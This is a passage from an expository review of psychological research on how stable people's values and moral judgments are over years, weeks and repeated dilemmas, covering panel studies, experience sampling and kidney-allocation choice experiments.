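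Smallenbroek and Stanciu's own growth model supports the same conclusion. It gives each person a separate straight-line trend over the years, and differences between these trends explain only 1% to 2% of the variance. In the two German panels, the corresponding share was about 3% to 5% for most values. The exception was conservation in the general population, at 10%. The two questions used to measure it asked about having children and a happy partnership. Many respondents became parents during those 26 years, so this score probably reflects family life more than respect for tradition.

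These shares underestimate total lasting change, because a straight line fits badly when someone's priorities shift abruptly at 40 or rise for five years and then fall. Half of the variance is an overestimate. Kelly's data point to a figure in between, since they imply that true scores correlate about 0.98 from one year to the next. If a typical pair of Dutch measurements were five years apart, drift at that rate would lower the correlation between true scores to about 0.90.

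### An early drop and a slow decline

The evidence fits a mixture of gradual change in people's values, measurement error and temporary variation between occasions. Gradual change alone would make retest correlations start near 1.00 and fall steadily as the interval grows. Error and temporary variation lower the correlations early and then have little further effect. For at least the first decade, this early drop accounts for most of the fall below 1.00.

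On Kelly's six scales, correlations averaged 0.72 over one year and 0.49 over twenty. They therefore fell by 0.28 in the first year and by 0.23 in the next nineteen. To separate the two influences, Replication Index assumes a constant annual rate of change, so that

r₁ = R·s and r₂₀ = R·s²⁰,

where R is the reliability and s is the one-year stability of the true scores. Dividing the second equation by the first removes R and gives s = (r₂₀/r₁)^(1/19). For religious values, s is (0.60/0.75)^(1/19) = 0.988 and R is 0.76.

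| Value | One-year correlation | Twenty-year correlation | Estimated reliability | Ten-year stability of true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Aesthetic | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Theoretical | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Economic | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Political | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Social | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

At these average rates, drift takes about fifteen years to lower a retest correlation as much as unreliability does from the start. The reliability here, like Heise's R, counts as error any occasion effects that fade within a year.

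The German activist panel has more waves and allows a rough check. Correlations between neighbouring waves, three and a half years apart, averaged 0.61. The four intraclass correlations average 0.57. An intraclass correlation is approximately the average correlation over all pairs of waves, which in this six-wave panel are about eight years apart on average. Lengthening the interval from three and a half years to eight therefore lowered the correlation by only about 0.04, whereas the first three and a half years lowered it by 0.39, from 1 to 0.61. The calculation ignores gaps in people's participation, and people who stay in a panel for 18 years may have unusually stable values.

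In the general-population panel, the average correlation was 0.45 both over two years (1990 to 1992) and over nine years (1995 to 2004). The lack of decline over the longer interval may reflect age. Respondents were about 21 at the start of the two-year interval and 26 at the start of the nine-year one. If values change faster in the early twenties, that would lower the two-year correlation and understate how much correlations fall over longer intervals. Correlations later rose to an average of 0.64 over the four years from about age 42 to 46. There was no such general rise among the activists, whose openness to change became more stable with age (from 0.55 to 0.67) while their conservation became less stable (from 0.69 to 0.54).

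Kelly's two correlations are just enough to find R and s, so they cannot also show whether the slow decline eventually stops. With three waves and scores corrected for measurement error, a constant rate of change implies that the correlation between the first and last waves should equal the product of the two correlations between neighbouring waves. Replication Index applies this check to a study of personality traits. The average correlation was 0.68 over four years of college and 0.62 from the end of college to age 40, which gives a product of 0.42. The observed correlation over the whole period was higher, at 0.55, so part of each person's position apparently persisted throughout. The same check cannot be made for values using Smallenbroek and colleagues' results, because they give correlations only between neighbouring waves.

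In the American study, materialism correlated 0.82 over one year and 0.75 over three, which implies an annual stability of 0.96 if the rate is constant. Over twenty years, this would lower the correlation to about 0.35, below the figures for five of Kelly's six scales. The scales and samples differ, but one possible explanation for the gap is that some departures from a person's usual level take more than a year to fade. Such departures lower a three-year correlation without adding to the decline over the following decades. For three of their eight scales, Thalmayer and colleagues found that someone who was above their own trend line one year tended to be above it the next year too. They found no reliable differences between people in the slopes of these lines.

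### Rank, group average and personal ordering

All the retest correlations so far measure how well people keep their rank relative to each other. The group's average score and the order in which each person ranks their own values can change even when that rank doesn't. Suppose three people rate security at 3, 4 and 5, and all three rate freedom at 4.5. Two years later, each rates security one point higher and freedom the same. The correlation for security is 1.00, but the group's average for security has risen by one point. The second person now rates security above freedom, while the other two keep their original order.

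Group averages usually change slowly. In the American panel, the average score for unmitigated self-interest would take about 52 years to fall by one standard deviation. In the Dutch panel, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or 0.23 over eleven years, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year. Larger shifts appear when a study follows people from youth into middle age. In the German general population, openness to change fell by 0.43 points on the four-point scale, or about 0.7 standard deviations, between 1990 and 2016. Among the activists, openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to its original level, so a study that ended after ten years would have recorded only the decline.

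A change in the average is the easiest kind to correct for in an old profile. If people of a given age typically become half a point less open to change over twenty years, a researcher can subtract half a point from their old scores. This makes the scores more accurate on average but does not show who changed more or less than others.

The order in which a person ranks their own values comes closest to what a value profile is meant to show. Researchers measure the stability of this order with a profile correlation, which is calculated across one person's values instead of across people. In the study of 270 young adults, this correlation was above 0.45 for three quarters of respondents over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. For the remaining quarter it was at or below these levels, even though the average rank correlations were 0.69 and 0.77.

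Zero is also a misleading baseline for profile correlations, because two strangers' profiles would usually correlate well above it. Most people put benevolence and universalism near the top. In the Dutch panel, both men and women did so, and they put achievement and stimulation at the bottom. A profile correlation of 0.45 between one person's answers four years apart may therefore show little more than that the person shares the common ordering on both dates. To find out how much of the person's individual ordering has survived, a researcher can first subtract the group's average profile from each set of scores.

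Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, studied 2,875 Australian adults over two years and estimated stability at different levels of importance. Values that people considered more important tended to be more stable, so the top of a person's ranking may be more dependable than the rest. Personality traits were about equally stable at all levels, often slightly less so at the extremes, even though their rating scales also have a maximum. This suggests that the pattern reflects a real difference between values and traits, not just that people who give the highest rating have no room to move up, though the study covered only two years.

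### Reports by people who know the respondent

Some of the instability could come from how people describe themselves. A person might interpret "success" differently after a promotion, or want to appear more generous on one occasion than another, while their values stay the same. Researchers can avoid this by asking an informant, such as a friend or relative, to describe the person's values instead.

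Informants know something about a person's values. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, found a median correlation of 0.47 between self-reports and informants' reports for the four higher-order groups of values. Agreement on the Big Five personality traits was similar, at 0.51.

Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, compared the stability of self-reports and informants' reports over three years. Informants' reports were no less stable, both in ranking people against each other and in ordering one person's values. If instability came only from how people describe themselves, informants' reports should have been clearly more stable. The study did not find this, so instability is probably not confined to self-reports.

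This does not show that the people described had changed. Informants' ratings can change with their mood, their interpretation of the questions, or their relationship with the person, which can improve or deteriorate in three years. Their ratings can also be too consistent if they formed an opinion of a friend long ago and never revised it. Comparing changes in self-reports with changes in informant reports would be more informative than measuring the stability of each separately. If people who rate security higher than they did three years earlier also have informants who rate it higher for them, real change is the most likely explanation, because one person's passing mood or reading of a question would not affect the other's report.

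## How the importance of values changes during a day or a week

Psychologists study how people's priorities change during a day or a week with experience sampling, in which they prompt people several times a day to report what they are doing and what matters to them while they do it. Surveys a year or more apart can show whether people's general priorities last, but not whether someone cares about the same things on the bus in the morning as in front of the television at night.

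### Value states in Schwartz's theory

Schwartz's theory claims that values hold across situations, but also that a value influences an action only when the situation makes it relevant. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) reconciles these seemingly conflicting claims by separating value traits from value states. People with a strong benevolence trait are more sensitive than others to cues such as a friend in distress. These cues raise their benevolence state for a while, but these people do not act benevolently all day.

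The circle of values also depends on value states, because it assumes that nobody can pursue two opposing values in the same act. A person can still hold both as traits, pursuing achievement at the office and benevolence at home, so questionnaires about general priorities test this assumption only indirectly. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) reports the first direct test.

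### Seven prompts a day for a week

The participants were 374 Poles with an average age of 24, and 79% were women. They first completed the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measured their value traits. For the next seven days, a phone app prompted them seven times a day at random moments between 9.30 am and 9.30 pm, and they had 45 minutes to respond.

At each prompt, participants described in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, then marked whether they had chosen the activity or whether another person or the circumstances had imposed it. They then rated how important each of nine goals had been to them during the activity, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). The goal for hedonism was "enjoy yourself", for security "avoid danger", for benevolence "help people you care about", and for universalism "help someone you did not know". The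 researchers left out tradition because they assumed people seldom pursue it in everyday activities.

Participants reported 13,873 activities, an average of 37 each out of a possible 49. They described 9,592 as chosen and 4,254 as imposed, and left 27 unclassified.

The ratings reproduced the value circle for activities people chose, but not for activities imposed on them. Random answers would not form a circle, so the ratings of chosen activities must contain real information about people's goals. Ratings of imposed activities, such as tasks a manager assigns, may depend more on what the task demands than on the person's goals.

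The ranking of value states also differed substantially from the ranking of value traits, and Skimina and colleagues suggest that value states depend more on situations than on a person's general priorities. For example, people usually put universalism near the top of a questionnaire, but in this sample it was the value they least often rated as very important to what they were doing. Part of this contrast may come from the wording, since the questionnaire covers equality, tolerance and nature, while the prompt asked only about helping a stranger.

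In her dissertation, *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, Skimina (2020) reports that value states varied more within people than between them over a single week, which means the intraclass correlation was below 0.5. Value questionnaires in the German and Dutch panels had intraclass correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 over 11 to 26 years. If both methods measured the same thing, people's values would have to change about as much in a week as in a decade or two.

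Some of the variation within people is measurement error. The researchers asked only one question per value at each prompt, so they could not separate this error from real momentary changes. A participant who hesitated between answering 2 and 3, and picked differently on two similar occasions, would appear to have changed.

Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, extended the design to three sampling weeks, five to seven weeks apart, with partly overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults. They compared the structure of values between people with the structure within people, for both traits and states. The between-person structure shows whether people who generally rate achievement highly also tend to rate power highly, while the within-person structure shows whether a person rates power higher at the moments when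 they rate achievement higher. All four structures were stable across the three weeks and fitted Schwartz's model to some degree. The researchers think the within-person structure of states corresponds best to his theory, because the theory is about conflicts that a person experiences while acting.

The structure of values can stay the same while individuals' values change. For example, achievement and power could rise and fall together in all three weeks even if the people who cared most about both in the first week cared least about them in the third.

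### What a rating of an activity measures

Participants rate how much a value mattered to an activity, so the rating depends on whether the activity had anything to do with that value. Someone who cooks dinner for their children may give universalism a 1, because this does nothing for strangers. If they donate to a famine appeal an hour later, they may give it a 4 without caring any more about strangers than before.

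The 2019 analysis shows how closely the ratings follow activities. Skimina and colleagues used only chosen activities and subtracted each person's average rating so that people who gave many 4s would not dominate. For each value, they then selected activities with unusually high ratings, generally more than two standard deviations above that value's average. For several kinds of activity, the table gives the value with the largest share of these high ratings.

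| Activity | Value with the most high ratings | Share of the activity's high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | Hedonism | 49% |
| Travelling by car, bus, train or plane | Security | 44% |
| Studying alone for school | Achievement | 43% |
| Cleaning and washing clothes | Benevolence | 36% |
| Cooking | Benevolence | 27% |
| Physical activity | Achievement | 20% |

A student who takes the bus, studies, cooks for friends and watches a film could therefore report four different leading values in one day. The table covers only extreme ratings, so it does not show how much of the total variation comes from the activity.

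Participants also seem to have misread two of the goals. The goal for power was "gain some advantage for yourself", and it accounted for 49% of the high ratings for sleeping and 28% for eating. People evidently took it to mean any personal benefit, whereas Schwartz defines power as control over people and resources. The goal of helping a stranger received more of its high ratings at work (27%) than in any other activity, and its pattern across activities correlated at 0.68 with that of doing what others expect. Skimina and colleagues conclude that participants partly understood it as doing their duty. These two questions may account for some of the difference between the rankings of states and traits.

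Even a correctly understood rating is not evidence of why someone started an activity. People may go to church because they value tradition, then think about their families while they pray. In a separate questionnaire sample of 703 people, those with a stronger benevolence trait did not practise religion noticeably more often, but in the Polish sampling study benevolence was often important during religious practice. Similarly, running and other exercise were most closely associated with the stimulation trait among the questionnaire respondents, but during physical activity people more often gave high ratings to achievement, pleasure and safety. Competition and the risk of injury may bring achievement and safety to mind during exercise.

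Skimina and colleagues propose a three-step model in which a situation activates a value state, the person's value trait determines how strong the state becomes, and the state motivates behaviour. Two drivers on the same icy road would both think about safety, but the one who values security more would feel the concern more strongly and drive more carefully. The researchers leave testing the model to future studies, which could compare people during the same activity, or one person during the same activity on different days. If one person's benevolence ratings for cooking dinner still varied widely from day to day, differences between activities could not explain the variation.

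Opportunity matters over whole days as well. Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023) separate how important a value is to someone from how far they manage to act on it in *Value fulfillment and well-being*. They first measured the values of 184 people in Europe, India and Türkiye, then asked them on up to nine evenings whether they had been able to act on five of those values that day. People who felt better than usual on one day were more likely to fulfil their achievement, stimulation and self-direction values on the next. Opportunity can also vary with the day of the week. Someone who values achievement highly may have a chance to pursue it only on working days, so a diary can show them acting on it much more on Monday than on Sunday even though its importance to them hasn't changed.

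Opportunities to act on moral values may be fairly rare. In *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each prompt asked participants about moral and immoral acts in the past hour, including acts they had only witnessed or heard about. Participants reported one at about 29% of prompts. If most hours offer no occasion to help a stranger or treat one unfairly, we would expect a low average for universalism.

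### Asking about the person

People give steadier answers about themselves when the question doesn't refer to an activity. Stoffel, Zintel and colleagues (2026), in *The link between the gender role self-concept and psychobiological stress*, repeatedly asked 82 adults how agentic (assertive and strong) and how communal (warm and gentle) they felt at that moment. The intraclass correlation was 0.62 for agency and 0.68 for communion, so 38% and 32% of the variance lay within people. These are self-descriptions, not values, and the participants were older than the Polish sample, with an average age of 40. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if tying the question to an activity adds variation.

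General self-descriptions also predicted the momentary ones. People who scored one point higher on the general agency questionnaire scored 0.62 points higher on average from moment to moment. For communion, the difference was 0.34 points. Average communion was much lower in the moment (3.45) than in general (5.01), while agency hardly differed, possibly because people need company to feel warm and gentle but can feel strong on their own.

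When participants felt one point more agentic than usual, they reported about 9 points less stress on a 100-point scale. This suggests that not all of the variation within people is error, since random error would not be related to stress. But a passing good mood could affect both answers, and in the main analysis the momentary ratings of agency and communion were not significantly related to levels of the stress hormone cortisol in saliva.

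In *The Importance of Specifying the Time Period in Repeated Measures*, 257 students completed the same personality questionnaires once a week for six weeks. The researchers randomly assigned questions about either what people are like in general or what they were like in the past week. Scores one week apart correlated 0.86 with the general wording and 0.72 with the weekly wording. Because the assignment was random, the wording must have caused the difference. The usual value questionnaires use the general wording, which probably makes their scores look steadier than the same people's concerns are from week to week.

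### The dispute over situations and character

Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about whether people have stable traits, given variation of this kind. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality scores seldom correlate above about 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation. At a correlation of 0.30, the scores account for only 9% of the variance in behavior. The philosopher John Doris applied this research to ethics in *Lack of Character* (2002), arguing that few people show broad virtues, such as honesty or compassion, in all kinds of situations. In his view, most people have narrower dispositions, so a person might be scrupulous about money and still lie to friends.

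Doris's argument is about conduct, and people can sincerely value honesty and still lie. Evidence that behaviour varies therefore does not directly refute the existence of value traits. It is a bigger problem for using a value profile to predict what a person will do.

In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson answered the situationists by accepting that behaviour varies and asking what remains stable. He asked people about their behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks and treated each person's answers as a distribution with an average, a spread and a shape, which he called a density distribution of states. Most people were outgoing at some moments and reserved at others, and behaviour varied more within people than between them. But each person's average was very stable, as Diener and Larsen had also found.

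Both findings can be true because averages of many acts are more consistent than single acts. The formula for alpha, applied to acts instead of questions, gives the expected correlation between two averages of several acts each. If two single acts by the same person correlate at only 0.15, two averages of 25 acts each correlate at 0.82. Mischel's scepticism is therefore justified when the aim is to predict a single decision, but Fleeson's confidence is justified when predicting how a person will behave over a month.

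A stable average may, however, reflect a stable routine. Suppose a woman always rates benevolence 4 when she cooks for her family and 1 when she commutes. In an ordinary week, she answers ten prompts while cooking and ten while commuting, so her average is 2.5. During a week's leave, she answers sixteen while cooking and four while commuting, and her average rises to 3.4, although her response to each activity hasn't changed. Mischel himself later argued, with Yuichi Shoda, that personality consists partly of such "if–then" patterns. To describe this woman correctly in both weeks, a profile would need to store her rating for each activity rather than only her average.

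How much a routine reveals about someone's values depends on whether they chose it. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* (Kesberg and Keller, 2018) cites evidence that about 70% of the variance in how people experience situations lies between situations and 30% between individuals. According to Kesberg and Keller, values could contribute to the 30% by influencing which situations people seek out or how they interpret them. In their own study of 238 Americans and Germans, people who valued power reported more situations involving deception, and people who valued benevolence or universalism reported fewer, but there was no clear overall pattern. In the Polish study, other people or circumstances imposed 31% of the activities, so a substantial part of a person's weekly average may reflect activities they did not choose.

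### How many prompts a stable average needs

The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to reach a chosen reliability, as long as a person's departures from their usual level are independent from one prompt to the next.

| Intraclass correlation of single answers | Prompts for a reliability of 0.80 | Prompts for a reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
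| 0.1 | 36 | 81 |

Polish participants gave an average of 37 answers each. The mean of 37 answers from one week would have a reliability of about 0.90 even if the intraclass correlation were as low as 0.2, which is enough to describe the person's week well. It may describe their year much less accurately, because all 37 answers come from the same exam period, holiday or family crisis.

Shryock, Condon and Weston, in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, studied this problem for emotions in two studies with a burst design, in which people answer frequent prompts for a short period and do so again later. An average of 14 answers per person was enough for people's mean emotions to correlate 0.50 across a year. This correlation is modest, since one burst then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the next. If single answers had an intraclass correlation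 of 0.4, then based on the table, we would expect 0.90 from 14 prompts. Most of a gap that large would have to come from differences between the two periods, which extra prompts within one burst do not remove.

Spreading prompts over several weeks therefore estimates a person's long-run level better than adding more prompts to one week. Suppose that 30% of the variance in single answers reflects the person's long-run level, 10% the particular week, and 60% the moment and error. The average of 14 answers from one week would then correlate 0.82 with the long-run level. Collecting 42 answers in that week would raise the correlation to 0.85, while spreading the 42 evenly over three weeks would raise it to 0.93. For value states, the weeks should also include a typical mix of activities, or the average will partly reflect an unusual schedule.

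A profile could also record how much a person varies, but this takes more data. Fleeson found that some people consistently vary more than others. Shryock and colleagues are more doubtful, since they needed an average of 42 answers per person before the spread of people's emotions correlated 0.50 across a year. For many emotions, the correlation never reached 0.50, even with all the answers they had. A week of prompts may give a usable estimate of how much someone usually cares about achievement, but a much poorer estimate of how far that concern rises and falls.

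## How often people change their answer to the same moral question

Researchers can give people the same moral problem twice and count how many change their answer. This keeps the question constant, whereas when someone rates benevolence higher while cooking dinner than on the bus, the activity has changed as well as the rating. Answers to moral problems are also closer to what the user of a value profile usually wants to predict, because they are decisions about particular cases rather than ratings of a general goal.

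People change their answers to the same moral question quite often when the problem is hard, and hardly ever when it is easy. Most people expect moral answers to stay the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) point out that nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, without learning anything new, seems inconsistent.

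### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017) tested 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart, on five sacrificial dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. People's average answers correlated 0.66 between sessions, which Helzer and colleagues consider highly consistent. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, each participant made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect answers. People kept their rank relative to each other, and their totals over many judgments were almost perfectly consistent. Fleeson had earlier found much the same for everyday behaviour.

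Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at single answers instead. Their 288 participants, nearly all British, rated the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, one death would save five people. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at 4. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. In the table, a reversal is a change that crosses the midpoint.

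| Dilemma | What the character could do | Correlation | Any change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a surgical patient whose organs would save five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
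| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard helps the rest escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people in hiding | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

Of the 49% of ratings that changed, about half changed only in strength and stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Another 11% of all ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, and 14% crossed from one side to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so many of these people did much more than switch from slightly in favour to slightly against.

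Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's average correlation of 0.66 is the same as the one Helzer and colleagues found, but it is for answers to a single dilemma, while Helzer and colleagues' is for an average of five answers. Since averaging cancels some of the random variation, single answers in the earlier study were probably less stable, correlating at less than 0.66. Part of the reason may be that a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a seven-point rating.

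Reversals were spread across many participants, who differed only a little in how prone they were to reverse. If every participant had had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, 40% would have reversed on none of the six, 40% on one, 16% on two and 3% on three. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and 4%. Only 5% of participants gave exactly the same rating to all six dilemmas both times.

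### How a good correlation can hide reversals

Psychologists often regard a test-retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and split evenly, and a week later seven people on each side switch. Although 14 of the 100 have changed their answer, the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.72, which is above that threshold.

People also switch sides when they answer on a longer rating scale. If answers follow a bell curve centred on the scale's midpoint, the share of people who switch sides between two occasions is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between their answers on those occasions. This share is 27% when r is 0.66 and still 14% when r is 0.90. Reversals in the dilemma study were rarer than 27%, probably because participants could choose "Neither" and because opinion on some dilemmas was lopsided.

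When most people give the same answer to a question, the correlation between their earlier and later answers can also be low even if few of them switch sides. The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation. If 90 of 100 people say no and ten say yes, and four on each side later switch, only 8% have reversed, but the correlation is 0.56. A few large swings are enough to lower the correlation when nearly everyone agrees, and reversals on the transplant dilemma were also the largest, at 4.6 points on average.

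Researchers who want to rank people by how readily they accept sacrifices need the correlation, which they can improve by averaging over many dilemmas. The reversal rate matters when someone acts on a single answer, as some psychologists have done by using one dilemma to classify people as utilitarian (accepting harm to one person to save more) or not. About one in seven participants would get the opposite classification a week later, based on figures from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who consider that level of error unacceptable.

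### Whether people had reasons for changing

A person who changes their answer after thinking about a problem has improved their judgment, or at least tried to. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited participants back for a third wave to find out how often this happened, and 241 gave usable answers. Ratings were slightly steadier from the second wave to the third, with an average correlation of 0.74 and reversals in 12% of cases.

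People who had changed a rating between the first two waves had about three times the odds of changing it again. This suggests that they had not changed their minds for a reason, since people who do should mostly keep their new answer. But it does not show that they returned to their first rating. Someone slowly becoming convinced that the man on the footbridge should live might move from 3 to 5 and then from 5 to 7.

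*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis on the same data, reports that successive changes in ratings tended to go in opposite directions, with a regression slope of −0.39. If ratings only scattered around a fixed level, the expected slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high rating in the second wave produces both a rise before it and a fall after it. If all changes were lasting and unrelated to each other, the slope would be zero. In a simple model that mixes the two, lasting change accounts for 1 − 2 × 0.39, or 22%, of the variance in weekly changes. This estimate is rough because it assumes equal scatter in every wave and ignores the ends of the scale. The other 78% could be measurement error or occasion variation, which cannot be separated with only one rating per dilemma.

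The participants' own reports also suggest that few changes came from reconsidering the dilemmas. Nearly half had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any of them. Those who reported a change of mind made about 17% of all changes between the first two waves and 19% of the more serious ones. These percentages probably overstate the effect of reconsideration, because they include every change these participants made, even on dilemmas they had not reconsidered. These participants also changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else, since they were 16% of the participants and made about 17% of the changes.

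Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether reflective people changed their ratings more. Participants completed questionnaires on open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking, and solved short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. None of the three scores predicted whether people changed their ratings. Two weakly predicted more serious changes, one positively and the other negatively. Answers to the items on enjoyment of thinking were not very consistent with one another (alpha = 0.47), so that questionnaire was a poor test.

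Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. People who feel surer the second time should move towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint were in that direction. The dilemmas also do not seem unusually unstable for moral questions. Rehren reanalysed 127 people's answers to the agree-or-disagree statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose scores have retest correlations similar to those of the dilemmas. Depending on the moral concern, 13% to 20% of answers switched sides over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. The dilemmas produced about as many reversals in a week, which suggests that most reversals on such questions do not require years of changing values.

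Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that this instability matters for philosophy, where judgments about particular cases often serve as evidence for or against a moral theory. Two opposite answers about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. If 14% of pairs of answers are opposites, then at least 7% of all the answers are wrong, assuming there is a correct answer. The true share could be much higher, because people can also give the same wrong answer twice. Rehren compares such a judgment to a thermometer from a box known to contain some faulty ones, which nobody should trust without checking its reading against something else. The argument is weaker against philosophers who use only judgments they have considered at length, because participants in an online survey probably spent far less time on each case.

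### Attitudes that people see as moral

People may be less likely to change their attitude towards a policy or a person when they believe that attitude rests on a moral principle. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) tested this in five studies with 1,395 people and 19 topics, ranging from gun control to coffee. Participants rated their attitude to a topic and how far it reflected their moral beliefs, then rated the topic again between a few days and two months later.

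The first study asked students about alcohol and compared those one standard deviation above and below average in how strongly they saw their attitude as moral. A one-point difference in the first rating predicted a difference two months later of 0.83 points in the higher group and 0.67 in the lower. The pattern appeared in all five studies. Certainty, importance and mixed feelings did not fully explain it, although in the alcohol study the effect was no longer statistically significant once Luttrell and Togans took these into account.

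People's attitudes were more stable on topics they personally considered moral, whether or not people in general did. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals, for example, should have a steadier attitude to meat than one who dislikes the taste. Participants who moralised most of their attitudes were not clearly more stable overall, which counts against the explanation that some people are both moralistic and consistent.

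The effect was small. It was clear for Donald Trump and same-sex marriage but reversed for coffee and recycling. Nearly everyone favoured recycling, which makes its retest correlation unreliable for the same reason as in the transplant dilemma. Luttrell and Togans did not manipulate moral conviction, so they cannot show that it causes stability. People may answer more carefully about topics they consider moral, which would reduce measurement error without making their attitudes steadier. Even a strong effect would not necessarily make answers to sacrificial dilemmas more stable, since a person can feel equally strongly about saving lives and about not killing.

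### Choosing which patient gets a kidney

Two or three survey waves can show that a person changed their answer, but not how often they would give each answer. Researchers studying kidney allocation have therefore repeated the same questions many more times, asking participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Developers use similar paired choices to build software that follows people's moral priorities, but they usually collect these choices in a single session.

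Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies with up to ten sessions in two weeks. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of imaginary patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. In the second study, these six pairs appeared twice per session, so a participant who completed all ten sessions judged each pair twenty times. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

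The researchers measured response stability, the share of repetitions on which a person gives their most frequent answer. In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy. Almost all participants chose the same patient in each, and response stability was 99.0% to 99.6%. On the three contested pairs, it was 85.8% to 87.9%. In one contested pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly relatives to support. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one such relative, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants chose A 63% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

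In the first study, patients differed on fewer characteristics, and two of the three pairs meant to divide opinion did not divide it much. Response stability was 94% and 95% on those two pairs, and 90% on the third, which did divide opinion.

The same behaviour looks more consistent when reported as response stability than as a reversal rate. If someone chooses A 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If people vary around an average of 86%, the overall reversal rate is somewhat lower, but probably still above the 14% for sacrificial dilemmas. However, Boerstler and colleagues selected these pairs to be hard and offered no "Neither" option.

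Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the second study, a window showed participants which patient they had selected and let them go back before the choice became final, which they did in under 2% of cases. On all three contested pairs, people also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients mattered little, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five characteristics and response stability was still 99%.

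The best predictor of response stability was how close the two patients were by the participant's own priorities. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each patient characteristic, summed the weighted characteristics into a priority score for each patient, and took the difference between the two scores. On contested pairs, this difference had a correlation of 0.43 with response stability.

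The formula for pairwise choices predicts this even if a person's weights never change. A difference in priority of 4.6 gives a 99% chance of choosing the preferred patient, and a difference of 1.8 gives 86%. A participant with fixed priorities would therefore almost never change their answer on easy pairs but would often change it on close ones, so changed answers alone are not evidence of changed values.

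Some people may be indifferent between two patients and pick either one. Boerstler and colleagues accept that such a person's policy can be perfectly stable, but note that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome. Developers cannot leave out close pairs, because they reveal the most about a person's priorities. If someone always saves the patient who would gain twenty more years of life, their answer shows only that twenty years is enough to decide the choice. To learn how many years they would trade for one more dependent relative, a developer has to ask about cases near the point where they hesitate.

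### How few repetitions inflate response stability

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with more people and fewer sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart. Six of the 60 pairs of patients in each session were repeats, and each appeared twice per session. The patients differed on up to eight characteristics, including past violent crimes and number of dependent children.

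On average, participants departed from their most frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for pairs that involved more trade-offs. In one of the easier pairs, one patient would gain five more years of life, but the other had the advantage on all seven remaining characteristics.

These percentages understate how inconsistent some people are. With two options, the more frequent answer makes up at least half of a person's answers, so response stability cannot fall below 50%. An instability of 20% is therefore two-fifths of the way from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

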